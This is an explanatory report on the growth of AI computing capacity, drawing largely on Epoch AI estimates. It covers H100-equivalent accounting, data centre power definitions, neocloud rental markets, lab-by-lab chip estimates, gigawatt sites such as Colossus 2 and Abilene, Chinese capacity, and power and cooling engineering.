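# The growth of AI computing capacity: neoclouds, gigawatt data centres and the market for GPU time

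## Chips, power and rented computing

AI computing capacity is the stock of specialised chips on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models, along with the buildings and electricity those chips need. Companies have expanded it very quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The computers at the largest site can now draw 1,246 megawatts (million watts), according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large data centres through satellite images and building permits. A supply of 1,000 megawatts would be enough for a city the size of San Diego. Many of the firms that depend on these computers rent them from the large cloud companies or from neoclouds, which are younger firms whose main business is renting out AI chips. These rentals have grown into a market with its own price indexes and shortages.

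### What the chips do

The basic unit is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, and producing one word of output requires multiplying and adding many of them. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another's results, so an accelerator can do thousands at once, while an ordinary processor does a few at a time. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs, or graphics processing units, because it first designed them to draw images for video games. Google's accelerators are called TPUs, and Amazon's are called Trainium.

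Accelerators are rarely used alone. One of Nvidia's standard racks, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs packed close together so that they can exchange data quickly. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the rack's processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data centre that does not serve AI. This high power draw is why the racks use liquid cooling and why much of the writing on AI data centres discusses electricity.

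Companies use the chips for two kinds of work. The first is training, which sets a model's parameters. The computers run data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, adjust every parameter slightly and repeat. A large training run is a single job that occupies an enormous number of chips for weeks or months, and the chips have to stay synchronized throughout. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained its 2025 model Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

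Inference is running the finished model for its users. The parameters stay fixed and each request is a separate small job, so a company can spread the work over many sites, and the load rises and falls with the number of people using the model. The sites can also be far from the users. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes roughly ten seconds to write a thousand words.

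The same chips can often be used for either inference or research and development, and frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, move capacity between the two. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between them in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research and development had taken the larger share in 2024, and most of that went to experiments rather than the final training runs of the models OpenAI released. Added capacity at a lab may therefore not lead to a bigger model, because the new chips may be used to serve users or run experiments.

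### Three ways of counting

People measure AI computing capacity in chips, H100-equivalents or watts, and the choice of unit can change which of two sites looks bigger.

Counting chips is the simplest way to measure computing capacity. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, reported in the *Prospectus* for its 2025 stock market listing that it was running more than 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024. Such a count is informative only when everyone owns chips of roughly the same make and generation, because a new accelerator may do several times the work of an old one.

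The H100-equivalent, or H100e, corrects for this. One H100e is the peak arithmetic speed of one H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022. To convert other chips, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. It counts "dense 8-bit" operations, where 8-bit refers to how coarsely the chip stores each number and dense means that the chip gets no credit for skipping zeros. For chips that cannot compute in 8 bits, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed. Google's seventh-generation TPU is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

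The H100e measures only a chip's capacity for arithmetic. Chips also differ in how much memory they have, how fast data moves in and out of it and how reliable their software is, and Epoch AI warns that an H100e from one make of chip may be worth more or less than an H100e from another, depending on the job. The conversion works best for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. It is less reliable for inference, where chips often wait for data from memory. The unit also doesn't account for networking. A hundred thousand H100e wired together in one place can carry out a training run that would be difficult with the same number spread over fifty cities.

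Real workloads also never reach peak speed. CoreWeave said users obtain 35% to 45% of the theoretical maximum performance, though it sells software meant to raise that share and so had a reason to stress the gap. Comparisons between two sites are still usable if both lose about the same fraction, but the loss matters a good deal when using H100e to estimate how long a particular training run would take.

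Watts are a practical measure because outsiders can estimate them. Chillers and cooling towers show up on satellite images, and companies have to state their power needs in permit applications. OpenAI is also the only frontier lab to have disclosed its capacity over several years, and Epoch AI notes that it did so in gigawatts (thousands of megawatts). But some chips do more arithmetic per watt than others. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which serves Anthropic, has 1,037 megawatts for its computers and 818,000 H100e, by Epoch AI's estimates. Oracle's site at Abilene in Texas, which serves OpenAI, has 824 megawatts and 1,019,000 H100e, so it gets over 50% more arithmetic from each megawatt.

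### What a megawatt refers to

Even with the unit settled, "a 100-megawatt data centre" can mean several things. Suppose a company plans to build two identical buildings and fill them with 57,000 accelerators, each drawing one kilowatt at full load.

The chips alone would then draw 57 megawatts. Their servers also contain ordinary processors, storage and internal wiring. Based on the specifications of a recent Nvidia system, Epoch AI multiplies by 1.53 to allow for these, which gives about 87 megawatts. Switches between the servers and some management machines add a further factor of 1.14, bringing the total to roughly 100 megawatts. This is the site's IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computers. Cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment multiply it by about 1.4 at peak, so the whole site needs about 140 megawatts, its facility power, which is 2.44 times what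 the chips alone draw.

The ratio of facility power to IT power varies with the climate and the cooling system. Across the 99 sites in its database, Epoch AI finds a total of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. At that ratio, Abilene's 824 megawatts of IT power imply nearly 1.1 gigawatts for the facility, so whether it counts as a "gigawatt site" depends on which figure is used. All these figures measure capacity. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, because machines stand idle or need maintenance.

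A company's contracted power, the amount it has signed for, can also differ from its active power, the amount switched on and available to installed computers. If the company has signed agreements for the power of both invented buildings, but only the first has electricity and working computers, it has 100 megawatts of contracted IT power and 50 megawatts of active IT power. Only the active power can be used to train or run a model today. The rest may arrive next year, later or not at all.

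Real companies have far wider gaps than this between contracted and active power. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had a little over 850 megawatts of active power and about 3.1 gigawatts under contract, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. By the middle of 2026, it had 1.5 gigawatts active and about 3.7 gigawatts under contract, according to its announcement *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand*. Nebius, another neocloud, had secured more than 3.5 gigawatts by the spring of 2026 and expected to have between 0.8 and 1 gigawatt connected by the end of the year, Converge Digest reported. Headline totals of contracted gigawatts can therefore overstate existing capacity by a factor of three or four.

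### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Most accelerators belong to hyperscalers, the very large general cloud and internet companies. The word has no strict definition, and CoreWeave has trademarked the phrase "AI Hyperscaler", but analysts usually mean Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that those five owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, measured in H100e, at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Neoclouds, xAI, research laboratories and companies that buy chips for their own use held the rest.

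OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind uses its parent company's huge fleet of chips, but has to share it with Google's search engine, advertising systems and cloud customers. xAI, unlike the other labs, owned most of its chips for a time. Since SpaceX acquired it, the combined company has begun renting some capacity to outsiders, including Anthropic and Google.

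Hyperscalers are tenants as well as landlords. Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents from neoclouds and lets the capacity on to its own customers, so there can be two landlords between a chip's owner and the person typing a question. Epoch AI credits rented capacity to the cloud company that supplies it, which means that a table of owners is a poor guide to which lab has the most to work with. Its separate estimates of use, for the end of 2025, look like this:

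| Lab | Capacity in use, median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that their order is very uncertain. The sum of the five medians, about 6 million H100e, is more informative. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world's total, that total is about 20 million. On these estimates, the leading labs were using under a third of it, and the rest went to recommending posts and advertisements, other companies' models and other uses.

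Renters usually measure computing in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour, so eight GPUs running for a day use 192 GPU-hours. In mid-October 2026, an hour on an H100 cost roughly $2.70 in completed deals and $3.50 at advertised rates, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

In an on-demand rental, the customer pays a posted hourly price for computing capacity and can stop at any time. The provider doesn't guarantee future prices or availability.

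A term contract is a privately negotiated rental of a fixed amount of capacity for a fixed period, from a few months to about five years. Most large ones are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the reserved capacity whether or not it uses it.

### From one shortage to the next

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the H100 had just reached the market. Over the following year, both established and new companies wanted the chip, and the large clouds could not supply them all. Neoclouds met some of the remaining demand, and CoreWeave's revenue rose from $16 million in 2022 to $229 million in 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2024.

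Rents then fell for two years. The research firm SemiAnalysis' composite index of H100 rental prices dropped by more than half between the second half of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to the price history that accompanies its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Many observers saw this as the normal depreciation of a computer chip, which loses value as supply grows and better chips arrive.

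The market for GPU time tightened in 2026. SemiAnalysis reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, and that on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU. The H100 was by then more than three years old. Demand was still strong in November, when CoreWeave reported quarterly revenue 168% above the year before. Yet investors were backing away from the companies that rent out GPUs. CoreWeave's shares had lost over 40% of their value in a month and some of its bonds yielded more than 16%, according to Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*.

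These swings have led to two disputes. One is whether GPU capacity became a commodity, a good that buyers consider interchangeable between sellers and that therefore trades at a common price. The investment firm Activant Capital holds that neoclouds are "very much selling a commodity", access to the same Nvidia chips that everyone wants. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told shareholders in the company's annual report that people who once saw its product that way had misunderstood it. He has an interest in the answer, since sellers of commodities have little power over their prices.

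The other dispute is whether companies are building too little. This could mean that buyers want more capacity than exists today, or that planned capacity will fall short of what buyers will want and pay for some years from now. Sold-out GPUs are good evidence of a shortage today, but much weaker evidence of one in 2029, when many of the contracts signed in 2026 will still be running. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, accepted in August 2026 that demand was soaring, but said in remarks carried by Euronext that the bigger question was "how diversified and durable that demand proves to be" outside the AI industry.

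## How much AI computing capacity exists and how fast it grows

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold accelerators equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At any moment, some of the chips sold have not been installed, and some of those installed are not yet running. Nvidia counts a chip as sold once it has delivered the hardware, and the buyer may be a company that assembles servers. The chip then has to go into a server, and the server has to reach a data centre, go into a rack and get power and cooling before it can run.

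Nobody publishes a count of the world's running AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates the number from sales. If a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to operation, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, the figure is about 12 million. Because sales are growing fast, each quarter of delay lowers the estimate by about 4 million H100e, a fifth of all the capacity sold by the end of 2025.

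Evidence on the real delay is thin. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. These figures exclude any time the chips spent with a server assembler. Problems can also affect the whole industry at once. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) recounts that cloud companies received many of Nvidia's GB200 systems in early 2025 but reportedly could not use them for months because the racks overheated. A finished data centre may also be only partly in use. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, which relies on a Bloomberg report, says the Chinese AI developer Z.ai has completed a 1-gigawatt data centre filled with Chinese chips but switched on only part of it.

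Applying one typical delay to every chip also causes an error. Suppose cumulative sales triple in a year, from 6.7 million to 20 million H100e, and that two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year while the rest start work at once. Assuming a one-year delay for every chip would give a running total of 6.7 million. The actual total would be a third of the 20 million plus two-thirds of the 6.7 million, or about 11 million. The example is extreme, but it shows why 12 and 16 million are better read as plausible totals than as firm limits.

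Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that pace holds to the end of 2026, the year's sales will add roughly 30 million H100e and bring the cumulative total to around 50 million. About 40 million of that would be running, assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and use. One recent count fits this extrapolation. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a capacity of 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than half the capacity of Google's whole TPU fleet at the end of 2025.

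### How the estimates are made

Chip companies rarely disclose how many chips they sell. For Nvidia, whose chips make up over 60% of the world's capacity, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* starts from the revenue in the company's accounts and divides it by prices from analysts and press reports. For example, if Nvidia earned $30 billion in a quarter from a chip that costs $40,000 and does the work of 2.5 H100s, it would have sold 750,000 chips, or about 1.9 million H100 equivalents (H100e). If the true price was $50,000, the estimate falls to 1.5 million H100e.

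Estimates of computing capacity based on Nvidia's revenue depend as much on the mix of chips sold as on their prices. By January 2026, most of Nvidia's AI revenue came from the newer B300 and less than a tenth from the H100, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An analyst who assigned too much revenue to the older chip would get the computing total wrong even if the revenue figure were right. However, Nvidia has disclosed total shipments for its two recent generations, Hopper and Blackwell, so outsiders can check their estimates against those figures.

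Other designers' chip output is harder to estimate. Google long kept its TPUs for itself and its cloud customers, so there was no sale price by which to divide revenue, and Epoch AI instead uses what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium. Large Trainium sites visible from above set a minimum, but the central estimate relies on indirect evidence. For most individual chips, the 90% interval runs from about two-thirds of the median to about 1.5 times the median.

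The total leaves out chips from smaller designers such as Groq, Cerebras and Intel, which makes it a little too low. It also still counts chips that their owners have retired, which inflates it slightly. This second error can't be large yet, because capacity has grown so fast that removing every chip sold before 2024 would lower the total at the end of 2025 by only about a tenth. Retirements would matter more if growth slowed and the many chips sold in 2025 and 2026 began to wear out.

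Epoch AI also uses the sales figures to estimate electricity use, multiplying the chips' combined power ratings by about 2.5 to get facility power. Its estimate for the world in mid-2026 was tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand of around 31 gigawatts. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing comes from the reverse calculation, estimating the number of chips from the gigawatts.

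### Is the stock still doubling every seven months?

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total capacity of AI chips had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, capacity doubles every seven months, or every six to eight months across the interval. This often-quoted rate is sound as an average over the period but probably too high for 2026.

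The reason is that the average includes the rush for H100s in 2023, when the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in a year. Since 2024, additions have grown 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. When additions grow at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at that rate too, because older chips become a smaller share of it. Growth in the total should therefore slow from 3.3 times a year towards 2.5, and it seems to be doing so. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, and a comparison that Epoch AI published in November 2026 put a year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times. Over three years, growth of 3.3 times a year would multiply the stock by 36, while growth of 2.6 times a year would multiply it by about 18.

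Epoch AI sees some sign in the quarterly figures that additions are slowing further, but the effect is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, by autumn 2026, but had booked no revenue from it in the quarter that ended in July.

Growth in H100e may also understate the growth in what the chips can do for users. In the November comparison, the capacity to run models as agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in the year. Faster memory helps with this work, but H100e doesn't measure it.

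### The largest sites

The computing capacity of the largest single site has recently grown faster than the world total. In August 2024 the largest was Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100 equivalents. Within weeks, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis passed it with 100,000. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all held the record since, and Meta's Prometheus site reached about 760,000 in May 2026. Colossus 2, also near Memphis, then became the largest with about 1.1 million. Epoch AI estimates from these figures that the record doubles every seven months.

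The power record has grown more slowly. The highest IT power at any one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. To compare the two, convert both to annual rates:

- Computing capacity: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times a year
- IT power: 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3 times a year
- Computing capacity per watt: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4 times a year

Builders of record sites got around 40% more computation from each watt every year, mainly by installing newer chips. The rest of the growth in computing capacity came from using more electricity. Over 35 months at these rates, computing capacity would double five times and power would double three and a half times. Better chips would account for the other one and a half doublings.

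This is faster than the earlier trend. From 2019 to early 2025, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled about every nine months and their power needs doubled about every year. Efficiency improved at a broadly similar rate in both periods, so most of the acceleration seems to come from companies building larger sites. But the later trend is based on less than two years of data from a handful of sites, so one large building opening a few months early or late can noticeably change it.

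Known plans suggest that the record will grow more slowly after 2026. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach around 1.8 million H100e by early 2027. In June, it projected that the largest site at the start of 2028 would be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million. Growth from 1.1 million in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028 would mean doubling about every ten months, whereas doubling every seven months would give 6.5 million by then. These projections cover only sites where construction has begun, though. Companies have taken some of the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, so a project not yet started in mid-2026 could be running in 2028.

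The data centre with the most power may not have the most computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle first as of early November, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power, and Colossus 2 second, with 946. Colossus 2 nevertheless had over a third more computing capacity, because it uses recent Nvidia chips while New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2. A megawatt of IT power supports about 750 H100 equivalents (H100e) of Trainium2, compared with about 1,200 of Nvidia's GB200.

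Even the ranking by power is uncertain. Epoch AI reports that its estimate of a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure about 80% of the time, a margin far wider than the gap between 1,037 and 946 megawatts. Its figure for the largest site has since risen to 1,246 megawatts. The growth trend is more certain, because the record for computing capacity has risen more than tenfold, which errors of this size can't explain.

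Most of the world's AI computing capacity is outside the giant sites. New Carlisle, the largest site at the end of 2025, had about 470,000 H100 equivalents, or 3% of the 16 million that may have been running worldwide. The 86 sites that Epoch AI tracked in September 2026 held an estimated 44% of world capacity, and the rest was in places it had not examined.

### What the leading labs have

OpenAI's disclosures are the best evidence of any lab's computing capacity. The company had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales a few months earlier, which allows time for installation. If OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when H100s made up 60% of Nvidia's sales by power and older A100s made up 40%, Epoch would count 60 megawatts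 of H100s and 40 of A100s. The method gives the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 390,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Over those two years, power grew 9.5-fold and computing capacity about 17-fold.

OpenAI rounded its figures to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so the 0.2 GW figure could be from 0.15 to 0.25, and the growth in 2024 is much less certain than the growth in 2025. OpenAI also did not say whether it meant IT power or facility power. If it meant facility power, its computing capacity at the end of 2025 was only a little over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI gives this reading a 10% chance, partly because a separate calculation supports the higher number. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at the rental prices of the time would pay for about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year.

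The main figure for Anthropic comes from its competitor OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less per gigawatt, since around half of its power probably went to Amazon's cheaper Trainium chips. Anthropic had about 470,000 H100e at New Carlisle alone and rented many more chips elsewhere, so the estimate of 1.19 million H100e is plausible whichever figure is more accurate.

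xAI is the easiest to estimate because nearly all its chips were at the two Colossus sites, and the company has stated how many it installed there. With Google and Meta the difficulty is reversed. Outsiders have a fair idea of what the parent company owns but not of how much its AI lab gets. Google had perhaps 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and its finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity served its cloud business. Some of that half runs Google DeepMind's own models for business customers, while some of the other half goes to search and advertising. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of the total at 46%, but anything from 32% to 67% is consistent with its evidence. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running, and roughly half of this probably went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

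The estimates for a year earlier are rougher still, especially for Google and Meta, but they give some idea of how quickly the labs have grown:

| Lab | End of 2024, median (H100e) | 90% interval | Growth during 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 214,000–775,000 | 3.8 times |
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 276,000–485,000 | 4.5 times |
| Meta's AI lab | 248,000 | 124,000–480,000 | 4.0 times |
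| Anthropic | 209,000 | 145,000–298,000 | 5.7 times |
| xAI | 203,000 | 171,000–237,000 | 3.0 times |

The five labs' combined capacity rose fourfold in a year, from about 1.5 million H100e to 6.1 million, while the world's stock tripled, so their share grew. The 6.1 million was under a third of all chips sold, but it counts only running chips, so it is fairer to compare it with the world's running chips. On that basis, the labs' share was 38% if installation takes one quarter and 51% if it takes two. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five probably had less than half. This still looks right, but it depends on most chips going into service within about five months of sale.

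The five labs' share also depends on whether it includes the computers Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. OpenAI doesn't control these computers, but they could increase its capacity by as much as a quarter. Counting them would raise the five labs' share by two or three percentage points.

The order of the labs has probably changed since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX, which now owns both sites, had about 1.4 million H100e there by mid-year, but its own AI lab could use at most 1.1 million of them. SpaceX then agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs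 to Google from October.

### China

Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of the world's AI computing capacity. They publish little about their data centres, so the best evidence on individual sites comes from satellites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of the country's biggest campuses, in Inner Mongolia, which belongs to Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. They estimate that it has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips in operation, 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

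Cottier and Bye started with the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so the number and size of a building's cooling units indicate how much power its computers can draw. The campus has three zones with almost identical three-storey buildings, but those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they are unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. This left four buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. To find out which were in use, they looked for water vapour above the towers and for coloured smears in the images where fan blades had moved between exposures. Three of the four buildings showed signs of use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that these three have about 170 megawatts of IT power, after allowing for racks that are probably empty.

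Satellite images don't show the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated roughly 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the arithmetic speed of an H100. Because the estimate depends on a chain of inferences, its 90% interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, but even the upper end is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

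The gap in electricity is much smaller. Horinger has 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2 and 7% of its computing, so Huawei gets about 40% as much computing from each megawatt. US export controls restrict Huawei's access to advanced chipmaking and memory, and China's abundant electricity makes up for only part of this. A Chinese site with the same power as an American one may therefore have less than half the computing.

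Horinger is probably not China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another campus in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 123,000 H100e, possibly used by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Huawei has a site of similar size at Wuhu. Z.ai's gigawatt data centre, which is only partly running, could be bigger than any of these. If it has the same computing capacity per megawatt as Horinger, it would hold between 340,000 and 480,000 H100e when full, depending on whether the gigawatt refers to facility or IT power. That would be less than half the capacity of Colossus 2.

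The national totals are even further apart than the sites. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. These provide about 0.7 million H100e, roughly a third of what Broadcom shipped in TPUs in a single quarter later that year. The main limit on Huawei's output is its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in the supply of this memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but its lead in computing per gigabyte of memory to widen from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios for 2028 puts Huawei's output of computing capacity at about 1% of Nvidia's.

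## What a gigawatt data centre consists of

In the strict sense, a gigawatt site is a data centre with at least 1,000 megawatts of active IT power, but companies also use the term for sites with a gigawatt of facility power or contracted power.

The definition also depends on where one site ends and the next begins. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they run AI chips, are near each other (usually less than 10 kilometres apart) and share either a hardware owner or a facility operator. Such a group of buildings is a campus. A training cluster is a set of chips on a network fast enough for all of them to work on one training run, and it may fill part of a building or several buildings. A gigawatt campus isn't necessarily one training cluster, because Epoch AI's definition doesn't require a network between the buildings and an operator can split a site between many jobs and customers.

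The table shows Epoch AI's latest estimates for four of the largest sites. The last column is rougher than the rest. For Abilene, it uses Epoch AI's estimate of 147 megawatts of facility power per building. For the other three, it uses the default ratios of facility power to IT power in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which are 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies.

| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power (MW) | H100e | Facility power (GW) |
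|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1.7 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.2 |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1.2 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 0.8 |

Colossus 2 comfortably meets the strict definition, but at least three companies share it, so no single lab has all 1.475 million H100e. New Carlisle has 18 buildings and one user, Anthropic. It exceeds the threshold by less than 4%, much less than the likely error in the estimate. Abilene has eight buildings with 103 megawatts of IT power each, and reaches the threshold only if cooling power is included. Prometheus falls short on both measures. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) describes it as a mix of weatherproof tents, leased space and ordinary data centre buildings along the full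 length of a business park.

Distance alone would be a poor way to decide what counts as one site. Google has a large data centre directly across the road from Meta's in Ohio, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, and nobody counts the two as one. A 900-megawatt project beside Abilene is harder to classify. OpenAI planned to expand there but changed its mind, and Microsoft took up the adjacent site with Crusoe, the developer of Abilene's first eight buildings, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Epoch AI lists the project separately, but if Crusoe operates both, the definition would also allow them to be counted as one site of about twice the size.

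### From the power line to the rack

Electricity travels to large sites at high voltage because the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, and a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. In a standard three-phase line, the current in each wire is the power divided by the product of √3 and the voltage. A gigawatt needs about 1,150 amperes per wire at 500,000 volts, but about 1.4 million at 415 volts, a common supply voltage inside buildings.

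A substation at the edge of the site receives the high-voltage supply. Its transformers lower the voltage to some tens of thousands of volts to distribute power around the campus, and smaller transformers near each building lower it again to a few hundred. Abilene has an initial 200-megawatt substation and a later 1-gigawatt one, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). Together they roughly match the 1.18 gigawatts that the eight buildings need at full load.

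Many sites also burn natural gas to make some of their own electricity, often because a grid connection would take too long. Abilene uses both grid power and on-site gas. At Prometheus, two 200-megawatt gas plants supply the nearby tents without a grid connection, according to Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*, which also estimates that the plants have 173 megawatts of batteries.

SemiAnalysis reports that the power for Colossus 2 comes from a plant xAI put just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Medium-voltage lines carry the electricity to the buildings, according to Cleanview. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) describes the fights over permits and pollution caused by the dozens of temporary turbines behind SpaceXAI's expansion. On 29 November 2026, Elon Musk announced a 500,000-volt connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority,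 the region's public utility, that would add almost a gigawatt. For comparison, *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid* (Faisal, 2026) puts peak demand for the whole city of Memphis at about two gigawatts.

Data centres usually have batteries that supply power from the moment the mains fails until diesel generators start. Meta left diesel generators out of its tent data centres to build them faster, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026). A power cut there would stop the computers, but a training job can resume from its last saved state, so an outage would harm Meta less than it would harm a bank that processes payments.

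Inside a building, distribution units divide the electricity among the racks. Power supplies in each rack turn alternating current into direct current at about 50 volts, and converters beside the chips lower the voltage to about one volt.

A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 or GB300 GPUs draws about 140 kilowatts, as much as over a hundred American homes use on average. This follows from figures in SpaceX's stock market filing, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) quotes. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts of server power, or 1.9 kilowatts per GPU. The next had 110,000 GB300s and 220 megawatts, or 2 kilowatts per GPU. That works out to 137 kilowatts for a GB200 rack and 144 for a GB300 rack.

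### Getting the heat out

Removing 144 kilowatts of heat from a rack with air that warms by 10°C would take about 12 cubic metres of air a second. Water that warms by the same amount would take 3.4 litres a second, so liquid runs through metal plates on top of the hottest chips. The liquid then passes through a heat exchanger, where it transfers its heat to a separate water loop that serves the building, and returns to the chips cool.

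The building's loop has to release the heat outdoors. Cooling towers do this by evaporating water, which takes relatively little electricity. Air-cooled chillers work like large refrigerators and blow the heat into the outside air with fans. They evaporate no water but use more power. Abilene has rows of chillers with 24 fans each, and at least six of the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate programme will use closed liquid loops that do not evaporate water, according to Epoch AI. Developers chose closed loops partly because residents worry about water use.

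Amazon cools New Carlisle directly with outside air, which is feasible partly because its Trainium2 chips draw relatively little power. Amazon's cloud chief said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of them were running in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) matches that number to seven buildings with 398 megawatts of IT power, or about 0.8 kilowatts per chip, compared with more than 2 for a GB300. Epoch AI expects air cooling to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack.

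Cooling makes up much of the difference between IT power and facility power. The ratio of facility power to IT power averaged 1.09 at Google's data centres in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, which surveys the industry, found an average of 1.44 for data centres of 30 megawatts or more. At those ratios, a gigawatt of computers would need 90 and 440 megawatts of overhead respectively.

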